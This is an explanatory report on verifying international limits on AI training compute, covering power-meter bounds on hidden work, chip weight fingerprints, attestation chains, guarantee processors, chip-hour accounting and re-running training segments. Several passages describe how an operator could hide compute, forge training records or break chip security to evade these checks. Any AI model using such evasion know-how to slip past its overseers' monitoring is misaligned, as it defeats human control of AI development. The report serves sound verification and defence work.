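Because every operation uses energy, a verifier could try to estimate the amount of compute by dividing the building's energy use by the energy per operation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much compute an operator could hide from a verifier who used this method. They assumed that the meter was perfect and that the verifier had already confirmed by other means that the declared work took place.

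The total energy E that a meter records over some period has three parts:

E = (r_d × D) + (r_h × H) + O

D is the number of declared operations and H is the number of hidden ones. The average energy per operation is r_d for declared work and r_h for hidden work. O is the overhead, the energy the equipment uses whether or not it computes anything. The verifier knows E and D but has only a range for the other quantities. Declared work could use between r_low and r_high of energy per operation, and the overhead could be between O_low and O_high.

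An honest operator could use as much as (r_high × D) + O_high, so the verifier can't object to any total up to that level. A cheating operator gains most if its declared work and overhead actually use as little energy as possible. The difference is then available for hidden work:

r_h × H ≤ (r_high − r_low) × D + (O_high − O_low)

It is easier to interpret this as a share of capacity. Let M be the number of operations that the machine could do in the period at full speed, and h the share of M that the operator declares (D/M). Dividing both sides by r_h × M gives the energy limit:

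H/M ≤ h × (r_high − r_low)/r_h + (O_high − O_low)/(r_h × M)

Hidden work also takes time. The declared work occupies at least a share h of the machine's time, which leaves at most 1 − h. Some number formats run faster than others, so let g be the speed of the hidden work relative to the declared work. The capacity limit is then

H/M ≤ (1 − h) × g

The hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the bound is whichever is smaller.

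Suppose an operator declares work that uses half of a machine's capacity. Each declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, each hidden one uses 0.8, the overhead is known exactly, and all the work is in the same number format. With capacity set to 1, the declared work could honestly use as much as 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 units, but might use only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The spare 0.2 units could power hidden work equal to 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 of capacity. The undeclared time would allow 0.5. The bound is the smaller of the two, so the verifier cannot rule out hidden work that uses a quarter of the machine's capacity.

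The operator also chooses how much work to declare. Declaring more makes the expected energy use more uncertain, which can hide more undeclared work, but it leaves less free time to run that work. In this example, the two limits are equal when the operator declares two thirds of capacity. Undeclared work could then take up to one third of capacity, and a verifier has to plan for that worst case.

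### The range on a real chip

Real chips are less predictable than the one in the example. Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on an A100 and found that it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). It depended on the format and the values of the numbers, neither of which a power meter can measure. The format caused most of the variation, changing the energy by a factor of 13.5. The values changed it by a factor of nearly two, because a circuit uses more energy when more of its bits change.

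If the verifier can at least confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. Hidden work in 8-bit integers can use as little as 0.51 picojoules and run at twice the speed. With these figures and an uncertainty of 41 watts in the overhead, the bound is highest, at 1.16, when the operator declares 42% of capacity. The bound can exceed 1 because M counts operations at the speed of the declared format, and the hidden work runs faster.

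It may be impossible to reach 1.16 in practice, because the calculation assumes the most favourable value of every unknown at once. Kimpson and colleagues tested how much a real chip could hide by comparing pairs of runs that did the same declared work and used almost the same energy, but one run in each pair also did hidden work. The largest amount that passed the energy test was 0.41 of capacity, so the true worst case for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16. The hidden work in these runs used 8-bit integers, which Kimpson and colleagues do not consider a practical way to train a frontier model. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, the upper figure falls from 1.16 to 0.66.

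### What further checks would add

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far the bound would fall if the verifier knew more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Condition | What it changes | Bound, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the number format of the declared work | Declared work uses 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation | 1.16 |
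| The verifier knows the clock speed and where the data sit in memory, and re-executes the declared work | The range for declared work shrinks to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles the layers of a real language model | The minimum for hidden work rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | Uncertainty in the overhead falls from 41 to 31 watts | 0.059 |

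Re-execution means running the declared work again on trusted hardware, where the verifier can measure the energy it needs. This measurement is useful only if the operator's chip used about the same energy for the same work. Energy use across four A100s matched to within 2% to 3%, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test different models or cooling systems. If differences in the verifier's hardware widened the range from 0.05 to 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be about 0.54.

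Clock speed matters because a chip that runs faster generally needs a higher voltage and so uses more energy per operation. A verifier who re-executes the work without knowing the clock speed gets a bound of about 1, hardly better than before. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the chip could sign a report of its clock speed, that the site could fix the speed by policy, or that an antenna beside the rack could detect it. Nobody can yet deploy any of these in a form that a verifier could trust.

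The last two rows are assumptions about the operator that the power record does not confirm. Hidden work would probably use more than the minimum energy, because the operations that use the least energy just multiply zeros. But the figure of 2.53 picojoules comes from only two arrangements of one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, so other useful work might need less.

Even the best case allows a lot of computing. At their rated speed, 100,000 H100s could do about 2.5×10^26 operations in 29 days. If the A100 figure of 5.9% also applied to H100s, it would allow 1.5×10^25 operations, more than the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The starting bound of 1.16 times the rated total would allow nearly three runs of 10^26 operations each.

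A whole data centre would probably be harder still. A building's meter also measures cooling and power-conversion losses, which add to the uncertainty about overhead. Kimpson and colleagues could not vary their chip's clock speed, so a real operator may have more freedom than their measurements allow for. They also have no version of the formula for many chips, because an operator could divide the declared work among the chips in countless ways.

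### Why "whether" is easier than "how much"

Metering for longer makes runs easier to detect, because each new record adds evidence about the rhythm. Even a tracker that misses the rhythm in most five-minute records can catch most runs within a day. But longer metering doesn't tighten the bound on hidden work, which stays at the same share of capacity. The total amount of work that the verifier cannot rule out is therefore about 12 times as large after a year as after a month.

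The operator also has more to lose by disrupting the rhythm than by changing the energy per operation. The rhythm exists because thousands of chips have to coordinate, and disrupting it made training much less efficient in Kimpson and colleagues' trials. The energy per operation depends on number formats and data values, which the operator can choose freely and the meter cannot measure. Energy storage is an exception because it can flatten the rhythm without affecting the training, but it is bulky equipment that an inspector could find.

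Detecting the rhythm of a training run in a data centre's power draw does not reveal the size of the run. The rhythm's frequency depends on both the batch size and the number of chips, and the size of the power swing depends on both the number of chips and how far each chip's power drops during the pause. A swing of 21 megawatts could come from 100,000 H100s that each drop by 30%, or from 37,500 that each drop by 80%. A power meter is therefore better suited to a rule that forbids large training runs at a site declared for inference than to one that allows training up to a certain number of FLOP.

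## What would a monitored chip record, and why would a rival state believe it?

A chip that is training a model holds part of that model in its memory, which is better evidence of training than any power reading. In 2023, Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they hold, so that inspectors could later identify which training run each chip had worked on. Much of the later research on monitored chips starts from this scheme.

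### Fingerprints of the weights

The scheme has four steps.

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level software built into a device) pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the operator's own storage. If the operator could predict these moments, it could swap in other weights just beforehand.
2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy, a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint. Changing any weight changes the hash, and nobody can work out the weights from it. The firmware stores the hash on the chip, where no other program can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
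3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, which contains the data in the order used, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. At first the verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from a registry, confirm their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. For each hash, the operator has to identify the transcript that led to those weights, and the inspectors test it by re-running parts of the training.

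The weights identify a run because they depend on everything that went into it. One chip may hold billions of them, and Shavit thinks it would be very hard to find different data and settings that produce the same values, though nobody has proved this. The operator could remove the storage drives from the selected servers and ship the servers to a neutral site, so inspectors would not have to enter the data centre.

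In Shavit's example, each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average. The chips in a large run wait for each other at every step, so a pause in one delays them all. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have 10,000 pauses a day, and if each lasted a second, the run would lose about 12% of its time. Saving the weights once every hundred days would cut the loss to about 1%. Each chip would then have a 26% chance of saving anything in a given month, instead of 95%, so inspectors would have to examine nearly four times as many chips.

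Shavit found no simple way for the firmware to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt at first, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator submitted to monitoring. Exempt chips would be an obvious place for a forbidden run, though classifiers like those tested in 2026 might reduce the number of exemptions.

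### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can sample these records in the same way as serial numbers in a registry. If a share p of the records is false and they check k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false (p = 0.001), 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3,200). The total number of records hardly matters, so 3,200 checks are enough for a million records or a billion. But the formula assumes that a check always exposes a false record. If checks did so only half the time, the chance would fall to 80%.

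Shavit applies the same formula to chips. To catch a run, inspectors must pick a chip that took part in it and saved weights during it, so p is the share of chips in the run multiplied by the chance that a participating chip saved weights. Suppose an operator has a million H100s and uses some of them for a 30-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Shavit cautiously assumes that chips work at their full rated speed, so the run would need about 39,000 of them, or 3.9% of the total. If each of those chips had a 95% chance of saving weights, p would be about 3.7%, and inspectors would need to examine 62 chips that month for a 90% chance of catching the run. At a more realistic 40% of the rated speed, the run would need 2.5 times as many chips, and examining 24 would be enough.

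Weights saved before a run passes the limit are not evidence of a breach, because the operator could have stopped there. These figures therefore apply to runs that reach twice the limit. To get the same assurance at the limit itself, the parties to an agreement would have to calculate inspections for runs half that size.

Shavit assumed that the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that the limit was 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would then need to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. By Epoch AI's count, the world had about 20 million AI chips in August 2026. Even if all of them were as fast as Shavit assumed, enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP would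 take only about 46 inspectors, because a larger run uses more chips and a random inspection is more likely to find one of them.

### From a secret key to a sealed case

Such a small inspectorate would be enough only if the chips' records were accurate. An inspector who reads a hash from a chip needs evidence that the approved firmware wrote it and that the operator has not changed it since. Engineers provide that evidence through a chain of protections, each relying on the ones before it.

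1. **A secret key in the chip.** Every recent Nvidia data-centre GPU contains a unique secret, fused into the hardware, and a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of these chips, traces a chain of five certificates that ends with Nvidia's own root certificate. A verifier who checks the whole chain knows that a message came from the holder of a genuine chip's key.
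2. **Secure boot.** When the chip starts, it checks the cryptographic signature on its firmware and refuses to run a version that the manufacturer has not approved. It also has to refuse outdated versions, or the operator could go back to firmware from before the logging began.
3. **Attestation.** The chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result, and the verifier compares it with a list of approved versions. Nvidia's chips derive the signing key partly from the firmware itself, so a chip with altered firmware would end up with a different key.
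4. **Protected readings.** Approved firmware is of little use if the operator can feed it false data. Rahman and Tajdari name two guarantees that their classifier needs from the hardware: the operator must be unable to switch off or alter the readings, and unable to insert invented ones on the way to the verifier.
5. **Fresh challenges.** A record that a chip signed last month still has a valid cryptographic signature today, so an operator could send it again. To prevent this, the verifier sends a new random number each time, as in the location test, and the chip includes that number in what it signs. If the chip also numbers its records, the verifier will notice when one is missing.
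6. **Tamper-evident casing.** A state that can take a chip to its own laboratory can probably defeat the other protections. But most physical attacks damage the chip, and Shavit expects inspectors to find the damage on the chips they sample, especially if the packaging shows any attempt to open it.

One failed safeguard can make the others useless. For example, if a state extracts a chip's secret key, it can sign false records on an ordinary computer, however good the chip's firmware is.

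### What current chips have, and what they lack

Nvidia's current chips already have versions of the first three links, because cloud customers want them. They are part of confidential computing, a feature that protects a customer's data from the company that runs the data centre. On Blackwell, one of the newest generations, the chips encrypt the data they exchange with each other and with the host processor, and a GPU releases the keys only after its attestation has passed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has used features of this kind to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic.

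A treaty inspector would learn rather little from this attestation. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential cloud computing, explains that the signed hash covers the software loaded at launch. An inspector could use it to confirm that a chip started with approved firmware, but not to check what the chip then computed. To record the computation, Baker and colleagues propose that chips sign a certificate for each piece of work, stating which code and data produced which model. Developers have already released a limited version of this. A treaty would need the certificates to be complete as well as genuine, so the operator must be unable to delete one or avoid making it. The firmware would also have to find the weights and data in memory even if the operator had disguised them, and nobody has yet shown how to do that reliably.

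Baker and colleagues doubt that current security features would withstand a determined state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for securing the first links of the chain of trust. Security experts told Baker and colleagues that chips should have a separate module used only for security, but Nvidia's GPUs use a processor that also handles other tasks. Engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw once the chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

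The chain also requires cryptographic signatures that nobody can forge. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the methods involved or mention attestation, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that today's AI chips use. If they do, a state that knew how to exploit them might be able to forge a record from a chip it had never touched.

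The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, but the US signals-intelligence agency, the NSA (2026), warned in the same week that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the built-in keys and code at the start of the chain) may be hard or impossible to update after purchase. It told owners to plan to replace hardware where necessary. It also wants organisations to set up post-quantum roots of trust and re-sign their firmware, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. States that plan to rely on attestation for decades would therefore do well to require the new standards in future chips.

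### A second processor beside the chip

If an AI chip's own security is too weak, engineers could put a better-protected processor next to it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes such a system, called flexHEG. A "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip and checks its work against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure protects the equipment from tampering. The operator could then show that a training run had stayed under a limit without revealing the model or the data. The chip's owner could set the rules alone, a group of states could set them by vote, or the arrangement could fall somewhere in between.

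The guarantee processor's connection to the chip determines what it can measure, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). In the simplest design, the processor measures the chip's power draw from outside, as an existing prototype does. A processor plugged into a spare expansion slot might also read the chip's memory. In the strongest design, called an interlock, the processor sits on the path that carries data into and out of the chip, so it can read that data directly instead of relying on what the chip reports. The paper also describes how a group of these processors could count the FLOP in a training run spread over many chips, so the verifier would learn the run's size as well as its existence.

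They compare four ways to add the system, which differ mainly in speed and security.

| Method | What changes | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | A guarantee processor on the chip or its circuit board | 3.7 to 7.9 years until older chips no longer matter for frontier AI | Chipmakers have to redesign their products |
| Retrofitted | A device in a spare slot, or a replacement network card or management controller | Sooner, and possible on existing chips | Easier for an operator to disconnect from the chip |
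| Firmware | New code on components that the chip already has | Sooner still, if the component's maker signs the code | Relies on existing security, and outsiders cannot easily audit it |
| Software | A program on the host computer | Soonest | Easy to alter unless the hardware attests to it |

Changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones, which gives the total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chipmakers began today, the built-in version would be ready between mid-2030 and late 2034. That makes retrofitting important for any agreement states might reach this decade. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, have been working on the software version, which would produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model.

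A guarantee processor retrofitted into an expansion slot conflicts with confidential computing. As Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, Nvidia's confidential mode prevents other devices from reading the GPU's memory, so the processor could not read it. Nvidia would have to change the mode to give it access. The data would also pass through several other components on the way to the slot, and a sophisticated operator might falsify it in one of them. An interlock on the network card avoids the first problem because it reads network traffic rather than GPU memory.

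Checking past work and enforcing promises about future work require different enclosures. For past work, the enclosure only has to show inspectors whether someone has opened it, since an operator who wants to look compliant will not risk leaving traces on thousands of devices. For future work, it would have to disable the chip permanently when forced open. Otherwise, a state could openly break the agreement, remove the guarantee processors and carry on computing. A government may well hesitate to install thousands of devices that can destroy its own AI chips, particularly if a rival helped to design them.

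### When each side fears the other's chips

Two rival states may not agree on who should design and make the trusted part. Suppose Chinese inspectors were checking an American cluster of Nvidia chips. The certificates behind every signed record would trace back to an American company. The US government might order that company to approve firmware that ignored certain runs, or to issue certificates for keys that no real chip held. American inspectors would have the same worry about Huawei's chips in China. The operator, meanwhile, fears that a monitoring device from the other side could steal its models or sabotage its cluster.

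Baker and colleagues suggest that the authority to approve firmware could pass from the manufacturer to the verifier. This would stop the manufacturer from quietly approving a version that misreports the chip's activity later, but it would not remove a flaw already in the hardware. Scher and Thiergart note that many companies contribute to a data centre's chips, including Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and the memory maker Micron, and any of them could have introduced a hidden weakness. A state whose rival has a first-rate intelligence service can't ignore this risk, though most chip buyers reasonably can.

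One response, proposed by Baker and colleagues, is for the operator to scan the monitoring devices before use and take a random sample of them apart. As with missing chips, if 1% of the devices had been altered, a sample of 300 would probably expose it, provided that the examiners recognised the alteration. But sampling does not help against a flaw in the design, because every device would have the same flaw. Examiners would have to understand the design well enough to spot the flaw, and then confirm that the factory had built that design and nothing else. Confirming this means comparing a scanned chip with its design files, which Baker and colleagues list among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

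Open designs would let both sides do the first part of that work in advance. Google's OpenTitan project has published a design for a hardware root of trust, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to adopt another, Caliptra. Both cover only a small security block, while the rest of the AI chip remains a trade secret. Scher and Thiergart note that open processors are far slower than leading AI hardware, so states could not simply switch to fully open chips.

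This favours separate monitoring devices, which can be slow and simple. Baker and colleagues recommend that both states use the same open design, keep it as simple as possible and perhaps develop it together. A state that planted a weakness in the shared design would also have to accept it in its own data centres, where the other side might find and use it.

States can also avoid having to agree on a processor. Baker and colleagues describe a way to do this for the computers that would analyse an operator's records. The verifier supplies, guards and runs the chips, so it can believe the results. The operator controls the room around them, where it blocks cables and radio signals, searches people on their way out, and lets only the agreed result leave. If each test returns only a pass or a fail, 1,000 tests reveal at most 1,000 bits, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16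 trillion. Scher and Thiergart thought that building a data centre whose hardware both sides trusted might require years of collaboration. Dividing control in this way could avoid part of that work, because neither side has to trust the other's chips.

If the operator's chips produced the records, however, the verifier still has to trust those chips. Timing tests need less trust. The method in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small differences in memory timing to identify a GPU without a key from its manufacturer. It is meant for people who rent GPUs, though, and it helps to establish which chip is responding and roughly where it is, not what the chip has been computing. A probe that measures electrical current is simple enough for both sides to take apart and understand, but it cannot record a model's weights. For now, a state that wants evidence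 as detailed as Shavit's fingerprints has to get it from hardware it cannot fully check.

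## How would inspectors check that declared work accounts for all the computing?

A verifier that cannot fully trust a chip's own records can check the whole cluster through compute accounting. The verifier uses the number of chips in the registry to calculate the most chip-hours the cluster could have run in a month (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). It then subtracts the chip-hours that were idle and those that the declared work must have taken. The remainder is unexplained. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours are left for a violation.

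### A month in a 10,000-chip cluster

Suppose that a site has 10,000 H100s and that inspectors review 30 days. Power meters show 0.7 million idle chip-hours. The operator declares two jobs. It trained a model with 250 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens, which takes 6×10^24 FLOP, and it served users with an older model, which took 5×10^23. Baker and colleagues convert such declarations into time with this formula:

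chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that a job achieves. An H100 has a rated speed of about 3.6×10^18 FLOP per hour. With a utilisation of 40% for training and 10% for inference, the account looks like this:

| Item | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7.20 |
| Idle time | −0.70 |
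| Declared training | −4.17 |
| Declared inference | −1.39 |
| Unexplained | 0.94 |

The unexplained 13% of capacity would be enough for a training run of about 1.4×10^24 FLOP, a seventh of the European threshold. If the same gap appeared every month, it would add up to 1.6×10^25 FLOP in a year, which is above the threshold. The parties would therefore have to limit the unexplained total over long periods as well as in each month.

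Utilisation is the weakest number in the account. If the verifier assumes 40% for training but the operator has found a way to reach 50%, the run took only 3.33 million chip-hours. The operator could use the other 0.83 million for hidden work without changing the account. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest operator managed only 40%, the unexplained time nearly doubles, to 1.77 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. They propose that the verifier assume a high figure, based on what similar clusters have achieved, and help an inefficient operator reach it, perhaps with some payment. They list better estimates of achievable utilisation among the open research problems.

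A verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from power readings, but the energy per operation varies so much that this leaves a wide margin for hidden work. The verifier also has to allow for repeated calculations. Training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass to save memory, then recalculates them during the backward pass. If it recalculates all of them, the chips do eight FLOP per weight per token instead of six, so an honest operator's total is a third higher than the model needs. Baker and colleagues would set a ceiling in advance on the ratio of operations performed to operations needed, and credit the operator with no more than that. A ceiling of one would prevent operators from passing off hidden work as recalculation, but it would also make training considerably less efficient. Ordinary inference doesn't involve this recalculation.

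An operator could also cheat by declaring the same job twice, which would account for twice as many chip-hours as the job used. Baker and colleagues suggest searching the declarations for near-identical jobs and requiring such jobs to be rare. They expect it to be harder to spot declared code that contains calculations nobody needed or ran.

A third version of the accounting credits only the hours in which the chips' physical signature fits the declared work. Kimpson's monitor did this check for a single chip. Every version subtracts declared work, so the verifier needs evidence that the work happened.

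### Re-running pieces of a training run

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original, as Shavit points out. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a method that needs less computing, meant for people who want to prove that they trained a model someone else has stolen. The developer saves the weights at intervals, and someone checking the claim repeats the training between any two saved copies. Inspectors could adapt this method to check training runs declared under an agreement.

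1. **Commit.** The operator gives the verifier hashes of its code, its data in the order used, and every checkpoint, so that it cannot change them later.
2. **Draw.** The verifier picks some segments of the run at random. A segment is the training between one checkpoint and the next.
3. **Re-run.** A cluster that the verifier trusts loads the first checkpoint and trains on the declared data with the declared code.
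4. **Compare.** The new weights have to match the operator's next checkpoint within a tolerance.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested this on small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights. They measured the mismatch as

error = distance between the two sets of end weights ÷ distance that the weights moved in the re-run

The error is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the operator did no training and submitted the same weights for the start and end of the segment. Nguyen and colleagues checked ten segments per run, each 50 steps long, and caught every run in which someone had tampered with all the steps. Runs with a faked final part were harder to catch. When a tenth of the training was fake, 31% to 49% of the runs passed, depending on the type of network. When 30% was fake, 2% to 4% passed, and when half was fake, none did. Checking 29 segments would be enough to catch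 95% of runs with a tenth faked, according to the sampling formula that inspectors would use for chips.

This would be practical for the cluster in the example. If the operator saved 1,000 checkpoints, repeating 29 segments would take 2.9% of the run's computing, or about 120,000 chip-hours, which would occupy about 170 H100s for a month. Saving more often would reduce the computing needed to repeat each segment but require more storage. Each checkpoint includes the running averages that training needs and takes more than ten bytes per weight, so 1,000 checkpoints of this model would fill at least 2.5 petabytes.

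Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by letting the trainer delete most checkpoints after each epoch (one pass through the data), once the verifier had drawn its segments from that epoch. They point out that a trainer who knows the total number of draws can tell when the last one has happened and safely fake everything afterwards. To prevent this, the verifier could wait to draw segments until the trainer has committed to the whole run, but the trainer would then have to store every checkpoint. The verifier could also decide separately for each segment whether to check it, so that the trainer can't predict later draws from earlier ones.

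Checking random segments gives inspectors good evidence that most of the declared training took place, which is what they need to account for the computing, but it could easily miss a small alteration. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the check would have had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of including any one altered segment.

### Why an honest re-run may not match

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits each long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split it differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that the rounding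 differences build up over a training run. Two types of GPU can produce AI models that are about equally accurate but make very different predictions.

Short segments limit the drift, but the verifier still needs a tolerance. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the tolerance should be above the error in honest re-runs and far below the typical distance between two separate training runs. That gap can be narrow. For one image-recognition network, Nguyen and colleagues' procedure set tolerances between 0.05 and 0.84. At 0.84, the operator's weights could pass even if they were off by most of the distance they should have moved. One segment passed even though the trainer had done only 35 of the 50 steps.

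The alternative is to remove the differences between machines' results. *Verde* (2025) introduced a software library, RepOps, that performs every sum in the same order on any hardware. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues used RepOps to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. Their company, Gensyn, released the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a tool for repeating any step. An ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple computer should reproduce a step down to the last bit, so inspectors can set the tolerance to zero.

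The run took 29.5 days on 48 H100s. It is by far the largest demonstration here, but it used only about 4×10^21 FLOP, some 1,500 times less than the training run in the example. RepOps ran at about a fifth of the speed of well-optimised ordinary software, and calculating a hash at every step slowed the run by a further 22%. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate nearly all of the slowdown from hashing, but it would be very hard to persuade a state that fears falling behind to accept the remaining fivefold slowdown.

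*Hawkeye* (2026) instead leaves the operator's chips running as usual and has the verifier's ordinary processors imitate the chips' rounding. In tests on several kinds of Nvidia GPU, the processors reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly every time. However, a hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip costs roughly 10,000 times as much as using one. At that cost, a verifier could check a few multiplications from a segment, but hardly the whole segment.

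### Records that only look like training

A successful re-run shows that the declared code turns one checkpoint into the next, but not that the operator originally produced the later checkpoint by training. Nguyen and colleagues cite two studies in which a forger could construct records that pass the check with less computation than honest training requires. Nguyen and colleagues did not test their own system against such forgers.

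Baker and colleagues collect further conditions that a genuine record should meet. The starting weights and the order of the data should come from random numbers that the operator did not choose, which rules out forgeries that depend on carefully ordering the data. Each checkpoint should show signs that the model memorised the data it was most recently trained on. The weights should not jump abruptly between checkpoints, which the verifier can test along the whole run with little computation. The declared code should also have the structure of ordinary training, so that it can't load weights prepared elsewhere.

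Compute accounting also makes records harder to forge, because forgery takes compute and an operator with few unexplained chip-hours has little available for it. Compute accounting and checks on the records therefore support each other, but if one failed, the other would be weaker too.

Baker and colleagues consider the random ordering a powerful defence, but they say that researchers have run only limited experiments on these conditions and that nobody has proved them sufficient. Developers can't shuffle the data for reinforcement learning beforehand, because the model generates it during training. Much of a modern developer's training uses reinforcement learning, so random ordering, the strongest of the defences, may not apply to a large part of the declared work.

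### Work that is not AI

AI chips also run weather models, physics simulations and searches for new drugs, and the accounting has to cover that work too. Baker and colleagues first suggest that the operator could avoid the problem by moving such work to other processors, or by doing it with neural networks, to which the AI checks would apply.

If the work stays where it is, the verifier can often adapt re-execution to it. A simulation saves its state at intervals, much as a training run does, so inspectors can repeat the calculation between two saved states. For a job that screens millions of possible drugs, they can re-analyse a random few. Some results, such as those of cryptocurrency mining, are easy to check without repeating the work, and an operator may be willing to show inspectors any work that isn't secret. For the rest, the verifier would have to judge from the code or the pattern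 of data movement whether the job is AI. Inspectors can also use common sense. Baker and colleagues, for example, would be suspicious of a major AI company that claimed to have spent a billion dollars' worth of compute on weather simulations.

### A facility that releases only a verdict

Re-execution requires code, data and weights that the operator would be most reluctant to show a rival. Baker and colleagues propose doing it in the trusted cluster, where the verifier runs the chips while the operator guards the room and controls everything that leaves it. For a re-run, the operator would bring in the chosen checkpoints and data. The cluster would confirm that they match the earlier hashes, repeat the training, and release a pass or fail result.

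The verifier's tests might also extract the operator's secrets. The operator could inspect the tests beforehand, but then it would know exactly what it had to fool. Baker and colleagues suggest that a program approved by both sides could instead limit what a secret test may do, for example by letting it run a model but not read individual weights. Human inspectors could adapt their questions as they went, but the risk to secrets would be greater because people remember what they see. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* raises the possibility that an AI agent could represent the verifier, examine everything and report only its conclusion.

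A verifier would like to repeat the work on the same type of chip the operator used, to keep numerical differences small. But if the operator's country designed that chip, it might contain a hidden flaw that makes false records pass. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator convert its code to run on hardware the verifier trusts, though they list building trusted clusters among the tasks still to be done. Software like RepOps would be most valuable in this case because it gives identical results on different hardware.

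### Tapping the cables

Re-execution tests only the work the operator chose to declare, whereas a network tap records the data the chips actually sent one another. The tap can be placed at several levels of the network.

| Position of the tap | What passes through it | Data rate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between chips, or between a chip and its memory | Gradients, weights and intermediate results | 1 TB/s or more | Makers would have to modify proprietary, tightly packaged hardware |
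| Between servers or racks | Gradients and other data shared across the cluster | About 100 GB/s | Misses what chips in one server exchange |
| At the building's outside connection | Prompts, answers, data sets, and any model that leaves | 12.5 GB/s on a typical link | Shows nothing of the work inside |

The figures for the first two levels come from Baker and colleagues. A tap recording 100 GB/s fills a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, and a tap recording 1 TB/s fills it in one second. The example cluster has 1,250 servers if each holds eight chips. With one tap per server, each recording 100 GB/s, the taps would collect about 11 exabytes a day, so they have to keep random samples. Even a sample of one part in 10,000 would come to about a petabyte a day.

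The samples in Baker and colleagues' sketch include kernels, the small programs that chips run. A trusted cluster would first run some of these on the recorded inputs to confirm that they do what the operator says. The verifier would then compare the traffic with the declaration. It could predict the traffic from the declared code or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic. Baker and colleagues call this comparison an unsolved problem. Encrypted traffic would make it harder, because the operator would have to release its keys to the chips that do the analysis or stop encrypting.

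Even without a complete solution, recorded traffic would make a declaration much harder to forge, because the tap records certain values as the chips exchange them and a later re-run has to reproduce those values.

The design for the outside connection is more complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre, without either side having to trust the other's processors. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier can later demand any part of it for examination in a secure facility. The hashes travel to the verifier by optical fibre, and a passive splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal so that the operator can check that nothing else is being sent.

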